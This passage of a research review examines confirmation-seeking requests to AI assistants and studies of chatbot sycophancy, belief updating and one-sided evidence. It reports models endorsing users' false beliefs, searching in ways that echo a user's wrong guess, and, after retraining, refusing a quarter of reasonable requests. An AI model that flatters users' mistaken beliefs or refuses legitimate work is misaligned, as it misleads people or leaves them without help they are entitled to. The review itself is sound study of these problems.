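With 24 confirmation-seekers in 100, the ceiling is so high that it rules out almost nothing. The ceiling also depends on the topic. Only 9% of the terms about crime rates were narrow, so even eight confirmation-seekers in 100 could in principle have written nearly all of them. The calculation therefore shows that we can't infer a motive from a slanted query alone, but we can't use it to estimate how many slanted queries actually come from confirmation-seekers, least of all when the query is about a family quarrel.

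### Whether people know their own motives

Self-reports probably understate how often people look for support for what they already believe. Kunda argues that people who want a particular conclusion still believe they are being objective. Asked why they typed "benefits of caffeine", they would sincerely say they wanted to learn about caffeine. Others may know they were looking for support but not want to admit it to a researcher. A low figure is therefore what we would expect if few people seek confirmation, but also roughly what we would expect if many do so without noticing. Still, it would be wrong to count a denial as evidence of the motive, because then nothing anyone said could count against it.

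Caffeine is also a topic on which people's views are likely to be easy to change, which is partly why Leung and Urminsky chose it. Urminsky says in the podcast that answers about motive would be "quite different" for hot-button political issues. Both researchers expect broader results to have less effect where people actively resist changing their minds. Few people care about caffeine as much as about who was to blame for a break with a sister, so 5% to 11% is a poor guide to how many people who send the third prompt want support.

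These percentages come from a question about purpose, but press coverage has often treated them as a measure of awareness. Young (2025), in *Your search engine queries also maintain your online echo chamber*, reports that fewer than 10% of participants were aware of generating a search term that supported their beliefs. Leung herself told Scientific American that people often pick such terms "without realizing it". That may well be true, but answers about purpose don't show it. A pregnant woman who types "caffeine health risks" knows she is asking about risks, and has good reason to. She would still be right to say that she wasn't trying to confirm anything.

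Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias* goes further and says that 90% of people unknowingly phrase their searches to reinforce what they believe. That figure seems to count everyone who did not report wanting confirmation as having written a slanted query, but on most of the topics, more than four in five had written a balanced one.

Experiments can also investigate motive without relying on what people say about it. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people chose between sources that differed in how rosy their predictions were. Those who preferred the rosier sources might have wanted to feel better or might have found those sources more credible. The choice alone could not show which, so the researchers ran a further experiment to separate the two explanations. An assistant that sees only the wording of a single query can't run such an experiment.

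*Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* describes a study that assigned people a goal for their online search. Searching reduced belief in misinformation on average whatever the goal, and the reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to confirm it. So even a known motive may be a poor guide to what a person will believe afterwards. But an assigned goal is probably much weaker than a real wish, and web results can contradict a searcher, while a requested list of arguments will not.

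### How people write to chatbots

The tool affects the wording as well. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a contested policy, such as universal health care or the cancellation of student debt, and write a short essay on it. They randomly assigned each person to a conventional web search or one of two chat systems built on GPT-4. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents. Two researchers coded the 391 queries without knowing which system each came from.

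About 20% of a typical participant's queries leaned towards their existing attitude and about 5% leaned against it. Most of the imbalance came from the chat users, whose surplus of agreeable queries was 15% and 16% in the two chat systems, compared with 1.5% in web search. Participants were randomly assigned to a system, so the groups should have wanted confirmation to about the same degree. Earlier research on spoken search suggests that the chat users' queries may have been more slanted because people use longer and more expressive language in conversation, which reveals more of their opinions. A reader who infers motive from slant will therefore suspect chatbot users of seeking confirmation more than search users, even if the two groups want the same thing.

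Logs of real conversations show how common loaded wording is outside experiments. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, gathered about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. They looked for leading questions about treatment, where a user asks whether a particular drug will work for their condition instead of asking what would work best. A language model labelled the messages, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of the 100 labels checked. About 23% of messages about treatment were leading questions, and about a third of the conversations with any message about treatment included at least one.

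Many of these questions probably have an ordinary explanation, such as someone asking whether ibuprofen will help because they have some at home. Paruchuri and colleagues found that leading questions often come after an earlier question about treatment in the same conversation, so the user may be asking about a drug that the chatbot has mentioned. Most of the suggested treatments were also not clearly inappropriate. When two clinicians reviewed 75 leading questions, one judged the treatment inappropriate in 26 cases and the other in 28, but both judged it inappropriate in only 18 (24%). When one parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home, the chatbot said that only a professional should do it but then explained how to do it.

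Paruchuri and colleagues tried to remove essay-writing and other academic tasks from the collection, but say it is still hard to tell a sophisticated patient from a student or a researcher. The headache prompt and the medical student present the same difficulty. Asking users who they are would not fully solve it, since some pose as clinicians to get franker answers.

Questions that contain a false assumption are another kind of loaded wording. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined 100 questions from one of the same log collections and found that about 13% contained a false assumption, compared with 21% and 25% in two earlier sets of natural questions. With only 100 questions, the figure could easily be off by several percentage points. A false assumption shows that someone is mistaken, or at least writing as if they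 were, but it doesn't show that they want the assumption to be true, because people are also mistaken about things they have no wish to believe.

Wang and colleagues also found that methods for catching false assumptions tend to reject true ones. On questions about cancer, every model they tested as a fact-checker accepted fewer than half of the true assumptions. An assistant that treated loaded questions as suspect could correct people who were right.

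None of these log studies could ask users what they wanted. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) is unusually explicit about this limit. The researchers coded conversations for signs that users misunderstood what the chatbot could do, and they describe their codes as inferences from the prompts, made without access to what users believed. Larger studies have the same limit. Anthropic used a classifier to find requests for personal guidance among about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, but this doesn't show why people made those requests.

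Slanted wording can suggest a motive that isn't there, and a neutral question can also hide a real one. On the social network X, users can tag a bot called Grok under someone else's post and ask whether it is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) sorted such prompts by intent and found that most were requests for information or verification. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), such requests usually reflect real doubt, but spot-checks found some users who tag the bot to mock the poster. These users have already made up their minds and are writing for everyone else reading the thread.

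### What an assistant can infer

The wording of a request gives only a weak hint about what the person believes. Someone who types "caffeine benefits" is a little more likely than average to think well of caffeine. An explicit request for one side is slightly stronger evidence than a narrow search term, because a person who writes "give me the strongest evidence that" almost certainly knows the request is one-sided. But a debater would write the same sentence, and so might a teacher preparing a lesson on conspiracy theories.

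A user who states a belief gives better evidence of what they believe. If the woman adds that she is sure the footage came from a studio, the assistant can mostly rule out that she is preparing for a debate. It still doesn't know whether she wants to hear she is right. People often state a belief because they want it checked, and the man who says he is certain he has a tumour is hoping for an argument against it. Models tend to shift their answers towards beliefs that users state, so a user who wants a belief checked may get agreement instead.

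Repetition suggests that the first answer did not settle things for the user, but it doesn't show why. A person who sends the sister prompt on five evenings in a row may be collecting grievances, or may be trying to feel less guilty and finding that the reasons no longer help by the next morning. A debater also asks again, because she needs a better second argument. An assistant can learn more from how the requests change than from how many there are. For example, "give me five more reasons" may reflect a different motive from "are you sure about the third one?" But an assistant can only compare messages it can see. In the health logs, 55% of conversations contained a single message from the user, and someone who opens a new chat each evening may look like a new person every time.

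Rejecting a contrary answer is the sign that most suggests a user wants confirmation, but it is also the easiest to misread. Paruchuri and colleagues noticed that one disagreement with the chatbot often led to another. They suggest that the user may be repeatedly trying to correct a mistake or may be pressing for agreement. The man with the headaches is not seeking confirmation if he objects that the reply ignored a symptom he had mentioned. Someone may also reject a chatbot's answer because it is wrong, as such answers sometimes are.

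Her reasons for rejecting the evidence are more informative. Suppose the assistant mentions photographs of the Apollo landing sites taken from lunar orbit, and the woman dismisses them because they come from NASA, even though her own evidence about the shadows also comes from NASA photographs. This double standard is visible in the conversation: she accepts the photographs she can believe and rejects the ones she isn't forced to believe. Even so, a strong belief could produce the double standard without any wish for that belief to be true. The assistant also sees it only after giving her the other side, which is too late to help it decide how to answer her first message.

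## What do assistants do when asked to support the user's belief?

Models' replies depend a lot on whether the user only states a belief or also asks for reasons in its favour. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases in six models, using 160 short prompts. Every prompt opened with a belief, such as "I personally believe that abortion is totally justified", and ended with a yes-or-no question on the same subject. In half of the prompts, an instruction between the belief and the question told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the user's view.

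The ten topics ranged from abortion and the French Revolution to gravity and the angles of a triangle. For each topic, the researchers wrote prompts for a belief and for its opposite. They used both "I believe" and "I think", but the choice of verb made little difference overall. Each model answered every prompt ten times.

### How far the answers moved

Adas and colleagues scored how often the answer went in the direction the instruction pointed. A model that always followed the instruction would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0.5. For example, if the user correctly believes that gravity makes objects fall, a model that ignores the instruction answers yes whether the user asks for support or for a challenge. The first answer counts as following the instruction and the second doesn't, so the average is 0.5. For prompts that only stated a belief, the score is how often the answer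 agreed with that belief, and 0.5 again means no overall influence.

| Model | User only states a belief | User also asks for support or a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Stating a belief had little effect by itself. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano agreed with the user clearly more often than chance. Gemini's agreement rate was 0.50 across all these runs, but it declined to say yes or no in about 8% of them and leaned slightly toward the user in the rest, agreeing 54% of the time.

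Every model endorsed the user's belief more often when asked to support it than when asked to challenge it. Qwen's score of 0.75 means a difference of 50 percentage points, while Claude's difference was about 19 points. Raising reasoning effort from medium to high made almost no difference in the three models where it can be adjusted.

In this experiment, asking for the reasons on one side also changed the answer to the question that followed, even when that question was about a fact. The score was 0.63 on whether DNA carries genetic information, 0.68 on whether gravity makes objects fall, and 0.75 on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Giving the reasons for a side doesn't require judging that side to be right. A lawyer, for example, can write a strong brief and then tell the client in private that the case is weak.

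These averages combine users who are right with users who are wrong. For the triangle, the score was 0.89 when the user stated the truth and 0.61 when the user denied it. A score of 0.89 means that the models answered "no" in at least 78% of the runs in which a user who was right asked for a challenge. A score of 0.61 means that they endorsed the false belief in at least 22% of the runs in which the user asked for support. When users stated the same false belief without asking for anything, the models agreed with it only 6% of the time.

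On DNA, gravity and climate change, the score for users with a false belief was 0.50 or 0.51, about what a model that kept to the facts would get. Most of the change in scores on factual questions therefore seems to have come from users who were right and asked for a challenge. The woman with the moon prompt is wrong and wants support, and these results suggest that a model would usually still tell her the landing was real if she asked in the same message. Her risk is probably smaller than the average scores imply, though the triangle shows that it isn't zero.

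The sister prompt is more like the opinion topics, where the instruction often had a stronger effect. On whether the French Revolution harmed society, the score was 0.84 and hardly depended on which side the user took.

The models also had to explain their answers briefly. When a user with a correct belief about triangles asked to have it challenged, one model pointed out that a triangle drawn on a globe, from the North Pole to two points on the equator, can have three right angles. This is true, but most people don't mean that kind of triangle. When a user asked for support for the belief that gravity does not make objects fall, another model said yes. It cited general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space-time and not a force, and then "Electric Universe" theories, which physicists reject. Someone who didn't know physics would have trouble telling which of the two physicists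 accept.

A model that has just been told to focus on one side could treat the closing question as part of the exercise, so a "yes" in these replies may be advocacy rather than a verdict. But the user asked a direct question and has little reason to read the answer that way.

The experiment's prompts also required a yes or a no, and the models rarely gave anything else, even on abortion, where a careful person might refuse both. The experiment covered only ten topics, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024. It included no prompts that only request a list of reasons, as the three example prompts do, so it doesn't show how often a model that lists evidence for a moon hoax would add, unasked, that the evidence is weak.

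### Taking the user's assumptions as given

When a colleague says she has to leave early to collect her son, listeners who didn't know she had a son simply accept that she does and carry on. Philosophers of language call this accommodation, and conversation would be very slow without it. The request "Explain why my sister was wrong to cut me off" similarly takes for granted that the sister was wrong, and the easiest way to reply is to accept that and start with the reasons.

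People don't accommodate everything. If the colleague's listeners knew she had no children, someone would probably speak up. Psychologists call the ability behind this epistemic vigilance. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, describe it as tracking how information from others came about. It lets people choose whom to learn from.

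Requests that rest on a false assumption show what happens when a model goes along with the user without checking the assumption. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. Earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, but the requests treated each pair as two different drugs. One example, from Mass General Brigham's press release about the study (*Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*), says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead.

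GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best, refusing 21. (The press release gives 42% as the lowest compliance rate, but in the paper 42% is this model's refusal rate.) All five models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do.

When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the Llama models behaved much as before. When the prompt also reminded the models to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. These two models could evidently use what they knew, but the original request hadn't led them to.

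With both additions, however, Llama 3 8B turned down 33 requests without giving the right reason, up from one. Chen and colleagues describe a patient who asks why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol because they don't know that the two are the same. That patient isn't trying to confirm anything, and a refusal with no explanation would leave them just as misinformed.

The researchers then trained two of the models further on 300 such requests paired with clear refusals. GPT-4o mini went from refusing 12 of 100 requests about cancer drugs to refusing all 100, and gave the correct reason in 79. But when the researchers tried 20 reasonable requests, it complied with only 15, and the retrained Llama 3 8B complied with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this balance acceptable because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests is a small sample, but an assistant that refused a quarter of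 reasonable requests would soon lose users such as the debater.

Models can also correct people who only want to be understood. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models statements of the form "I believe that X" and asked "Do I believe that X?", sometimes replacing "believe" with "think", "suppose" or "am certain". The right answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models answered yes only 48% of the time on average. Many answered whether X was true instead. Telling the models not to check facts raised the figure to 81%, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

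If the woman with the moon prompt asked one of these models to confirm her stated belief about Apollo, it might tell her she was wrong. If she then asked for help arguing that Apollo was a hoax, the same model might help her. Neither reply would give her what she needed, and a measure of how often a model agrees with users would detect only one of these failures.

### The user's word against someone else's

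Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggest in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much sycophancy occurs because models revise their answers in response to whatever information the prompt contains, and give a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. They call this a lapse in epistemic vigilance. Their account differs from a common explanation, which is that training rewards models for pleasing people. In work with Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, Cheng also uses accommodation and vigilance to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

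The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to two recent Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), and kept those the models answered correctly. They then added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, influenced them far more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

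If the woman who wrote the moon prompt adds that a retired NASA engineer has confirmed the studio footage, that claim may influence the assistant more than her own certainty does, even though the assistant has only her word that the engineer exists.

In another test, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim influenced the answers about as much as before. That counts against the idea that the models were flattering a person they expected to read the reply. Training could still be the cause, because models that learned to agree from people's approval might keep agreeing when nobody is there to approve.

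A model's resistance to the user can also lead it to reject correct suggestions. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less likely to adopt suggestions in general, including when it was wrong and the suggestion was right, so the first comparison alone makes it look much less sycophantic than the two together do. Instructions against sycophancy similarly made a single model less responsive to both the user and good sources.

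The researchers found the same connection inside two small models whose weights are public. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to the user, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

A crude fix of this kind might harm the man with the headaches. An assistant should give little weight to his belief that he has a tumour, but a lot to his report that the headaches began the week he changed his medication. Both are unsupported statements from a worried user, so the fix might not distinguish them.

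These experiments used questions with a right answer. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism makes models validate users' moral judgements too readily, so responses to the sister prompt may need a separate explanation.

### What a search agent looks for

Many assistants can now search for documents before they answer. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested whether this protects users who start from a mistaken idea. They invented small collections of short documents about fictional people and events, so that no model could already know the answers. An agent (here, a model with tools for searching and opening documents) had up to eight actions to answer a question such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can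 you check?"

This user explicitly asks for a check, so the message is about as far from confirmation-seeking as one that states a belief can be. The guess still cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four other models, Qwen3-Next, MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, lost between 15 and 34 points. The researchers detected no loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

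Xiao and Yu recorded every search and every document an agent opened, so they could see where the agents went wrong. The two GPT models' searches mostly never turned up the evidence against the user's guess. For Luna, the share of runs in which any such document appeared in the search results fell by 55.5 percentage points. Qwen3-Next usually had the evidence in its results but opened it much less often. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax generally opened it but often still answered wrongly. MiniMax went along with the user's guess in 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document contradicting that guess.

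The GPT result resembles people's own narrow searches. Luna tended to put the guessed name into its queries, and the search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents about that name. Xiao and Yu point out that they can't tell whether Luna preferred the user's answer or simply repeated the user's words. A search engine that matched meanings instead of keywords might have returned a better mix. If the man with the headaches asks an assistant to check whether he has a tumour, and it searches for "brain tumour headache symptoms", he may get the same one-sided results he would have found himself, and the assistant may seem to endorse them.

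Sonnet 5 behaved very differently in the two most recent studies. It readily adopted users' suggestions on the exam questions, but a user's wrong guess did not detectably worsen its answers here. Possible reasons include that the model had documents to consult here, and that the user admitted to being unsure and asked for a check. Whatever the reason, a model's sycophancy score on one kind of task may not predict how it will treat a user's belief on another.

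Xiao and Yu also told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Qwen3-Next then opened opposing documents 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points even though it opened hardly any more opposing documents, so it apparently made better use of what it was already reading. MiniMax opened opposing documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

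## Do requested arguments change the mind of the person who asked?

The more likely an assistant was to write the requested case even if the claim were false, the less that case should change the reader's mind. A fluent model can write a decent case for almost anything, so the fact that it has written one is very weak evidence for the claim.

Suppose the man with the headaches thinks there is a 20% chance that he has a tumour, which is far too high for someone with nothing but headaches, and that an assistant would give him a convincing list of reasons 95% of the time if he had a tumour and 90% of the time if he didn't. Out of 1,000 people who really had a 20% chance, 200 would have a tumour, and 190 of them would get a convincing list. Of the 800 without a tumour, 720 would get one too. So 190 of the 910 people with a convincing list would have a tumour, or about 21%, which means the list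 should hardly add to his worry.

Statisticians call the first probability divided by the second the likelihood ratio. Here it is about 1.06, and a ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the list was no evidence either way. But he may read the list as if it came from a doctor who had examined him and had no reason to favour either answer. Such a list might be four times as likely if he had a tumour as if he didn't, which would raise his estimate from 20% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same text can change his estimate by very different amounts, depending on what he takes it to be.

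The error also grows with repetition. If he asks on three evenings and treats each list as independent evidence, his confidence rises from 20% to 94%. A reader who knew the lists were written on request would still be below 23%, and even that is too high, because three lists from one model mostly repeat the same material.

An ideal reader can still learn something from a requested list. The list might mention that tumour headaches can be worse in the morning, and the man might realise that his are. His symptom is then evidence of a tumour, although he would also need to know how many people without tumours have it.

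The reader can also learn from how strong the case is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that NASA staged the moon landing. They also think that strong evidence, such as a confession with documents, would have a 60% chance of having emerged by now if the landing was staged, and a 2% chance if it was real. They ask an assistant for the strongest evidence of a hoax and get only arguments about shadows and missing stars. If they trust the assistant to have found the best evidence there is, their belief in the hoax should fall to about 9%.

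People do sometimes react to poor arguments this way. Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow describe a "weak evidence effect", in which people given weak evidence for a prediction can think it less likely than people given no evidence (Brown University, 2011). But the woman with the moon prompt would have to notice that the evidence was weak, and people tend not to look hard at arguments for what they already believe.

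### Readers who know they have seen one side

We might expect the man with the headaches to allow for the slant, since he asked for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people make this allowance when they have no stake in the answer. They gave 137 students short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing after he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Some students read only one side's arguments, while others read both. All of them predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would find for the plaintiff.

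The researchers repeatedly told students who read only one side's arguments, in writing and in person, that the jurors had seen more than the students had. They also made the missing arguments easy to guess by having neither side add facts to the background that everyone had read. Yet students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's and 11.3 among those who read both. When actors delivered longer versions of the arguments on video, the gap between the one-sided groups grew to nearly five votes.

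The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. When asked for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave ranges averaging 10.4 jurors wide, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. Their predictions were generally no more accurate, and often less so. In a later experiment, 60% of students said seeing both sides would make them more confident, so most people seem to recognize that missing evidence is a reason to be less confident, without acting on it. Brenner and colleagues suggest that a consistent story feels more certain than a conflicting one.

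In that later experiment, half the students rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read before they predicted the vote. This reduced the gap in predictions between readers of opposite sides from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. On average, the students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker. So the students who weren't asked probably went wrong because they hadn't given the other side's case much thought, not because they considered it poor.

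The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, and small when the jurors nearly all agreed. A family quarrel is probably closer to the first situation. The sister prompt also resembles these experiments because the person asking often knows enough to guess what the sister would say. The evidence on the moon landing is overwhelmingly on one side, but that may not protect the woman who asks about it. The students had a neutral summary of the facts, whereas she may get most of hers from the hoax argument.

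Predicting a jury's vote is different from forming one's own belief, and the students could not calculate exactly how far to adjust. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) avoided both problems by using numbers. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and they earned more the closer they came. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, and added others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

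In one round, a participant first saw 150 and guessed that the average was above 100. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and the best assumption was that each was 70, which makes the average of all six numbers 110. Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The participants' average answer was 119. In a comparison group, the computer also showed a 70 in place of each hidden number, and the average answer was 110.

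Researchers use the term "selection neglect" for this failure to discount evidence for the way it was selected. Enke measured it on a scale from 0, for a perfect correction, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Depending on the method of analysis, neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher when the numbers were hidden. But few people consistently made half the correction. About half the participants answered consistently enough to classify, and 87% of those either corrected perfectly or ignored the hidden numbers. If readers of requested arguments are similarly divided, an average belief of 35% after the headache list could come from some people at 21% and others at 50%.

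Most participants could make the correction. When asked directly for the average of numbers that were all above or all below 100, nearly 80% gave the right answer. An on-screen hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. Feedback on six earlier rounds didn't help. More complicated numbers increased neglect, even in rounds where the hidden numbers were just as easy to work out, apparently because the arithmetic took up people's attention. A long technical answer about lunar photography could have the same effect on the woman with the moon prompt.

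These participants had a financial reason to be accurate and no reason to prefer a high or a low average, so selection neglect doesn't require motivated reasoning. In real life, though, someone may both fail to think of the missing evidence and hope it isn't there. The missing evidence is also much harder to reconstruct when it concerns medicine or photography than when it is a number below 100.

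### Making the case oneself

People who argue for a position often come to believe it, even if someone else chose it. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give talks in favour of assigned positions while other students listened. The speakers generally moved further towards those positions than the listeners did, though not on every topic. Many laboratory studies have since found such self-persuasion, including some in which people played lawyers or negotiators on a randomly chosen side.

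Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the effect in experienced debaters at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned teams to propose or oppose a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed the speakers just before the debates began. The study included 473 debaters from 58 countries and covered 19 motions.

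Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters were more likely to believe a factual claim if it would help their side. Debaters were also more confident that teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win, which confidence in their own speaking cannot explain. These differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study found only weak evidence that debaters gave more money to charities that fitted their side. Overall, the effects were about 21% as large as the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory effects may be larger because researchers choose unusually polarising issues, or because journals favour large effects.

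The gap between the two sides was about the same after an hour of debate, though debaters now listed more arguments for their opponents. Raising the reward for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 didn't reliably reduce it either. More experienced debaters showed less bias in their factual beliefs but were just as overconfident about their side. So the debater with the moon brief may still believe it a little more after the opposing team has answered. But that team's case would be far stronger than in a normal competition debate, because organisers choose motions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

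Asking an AI for an argument is a much smaller commitment than making one. A debater has to think of reasons, choose the ones most likely to persuade, and defend them in public. The woman with the moon prompt types one sentence and reads the reply, so in that respect she is more like Janis and King's listeners than their speakers. The man preparing for mediation is closer to a speaker, since he will edit the statement and present it as his own.

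One cause of the debaters' self-persuasion may also affect someone who asks an AI to argue for her view. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters persuaded themselves partly because they put more effort into arguments for their own side, apparently without allowing for this when they judged which side was stronger. An assistant can leave her with the same imbalance of arguments without any effort on her part. But unlike the debaters, she chose her side because she believes it, so these experiments can't show how much a requested argument would add to her belief.

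### When the evidence depends on what the user says

A chatbot can give a user selected evidence even if nobody has asked for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who updates their beliefs perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot gives a fair sample of the evidence. When the user states a hypothesis, the chatbot replies with an example one would expect if that hypothesis were true, and the user counts it as independent support. After enough rounds, the user is nearly certain of whatever they first suggested.

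Their mathematics also shows that the average belief across many users doesn't move, which seems to contradict this. Imagine 100 people who each think there is a 20% chance that their headaches come from a tumour and an 80% chance that they come from tension. If 20 of them suggest a tumour to a chatbot and 80 suggest tension, each will become sure of the explanation they suggested. The average belief in a tumour is still 20%, though everyone is now certain and nobody has learned anything.

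The average stays the same only if people suggest explanations as often as they believe them. The man with the headaches asks about a tumour because it frightens him, even though he may think tension is more likely. If all 100 people asked about a tumour, all 100 would come to think one more likely, and the average would rise.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were. After each of the first two rounds, the chatbot gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, or 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule.

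| How the chatbot chose sequences | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot praised participants but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. Contradicting people's guesses made them much less confident. More of them found the rule than in the group who saw confirming sequences (14.1% against 8.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Counterexamples can show people that they are wrong without helping them find the right answer. Comparisons with the group who saw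 random sequences are less secure because fewer of them finished, with 16% giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences.

These participants were trying to find a rule, and nobody told them that the chatbot might be choosing examples to suit them. Someone who types "Give me the strongest evidence that the moon landing was faked" has chosen the slant herself. The model's second assumption, that the user takes the sample to be fair, is therefore much less plausible for her, unless she forgets her own request as she reads.

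In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who do suspect a slant. Each simulated user discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence and mentions one. Sometimes it picks one at random, and sometimes it says whatever would best support the user's opinion. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

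When the chatbot really was impartial, users who assumed so almost never became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. When it always said whatever would best support the user's view, true or not, this happened half the time. Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped, but users were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when it selected facts to please them in only a tenth of its replies.

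Other simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was from its replies. These users were misled much less often. A chatbot that nearly always made things up to please them misled them least, because they soon noticed and stopped trusting it. A chatbot that selected true facts was harder to detect, and misled them more than one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues also mention two real users who developed delusions during long conversations. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but continued to spiral.

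The title's claim about ideal reasoners is true, but the large effects come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot. The rules of probability imply that a user who starts undecided and has the right picture of how chatbots may behave will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 100, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. A rate of one in 100 would still affect many people if millions had such conversations.

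Self-directed requests are a special case because the user already knows the reply will be slanted. In the simulations, each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. If a user knows that the chatbot looked at two true facts and would mention a supportive one if it could, a supportive fact has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 1.5 if the chatbot had picked a fact at random. With ten facts to choose from, the ratio would fall to about 1.006, because the chatbot would almost always find a supportive one. The Apollo programme left thousands of photographs and many hours of film, so the woman should expect some of it to look odd whether or not the landing was real.

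### Conversations with agreeable chatbots

Real conversations with chatbots can change people's views in the way these models predict. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. The experiments covered four topics and four language models. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves more highly on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

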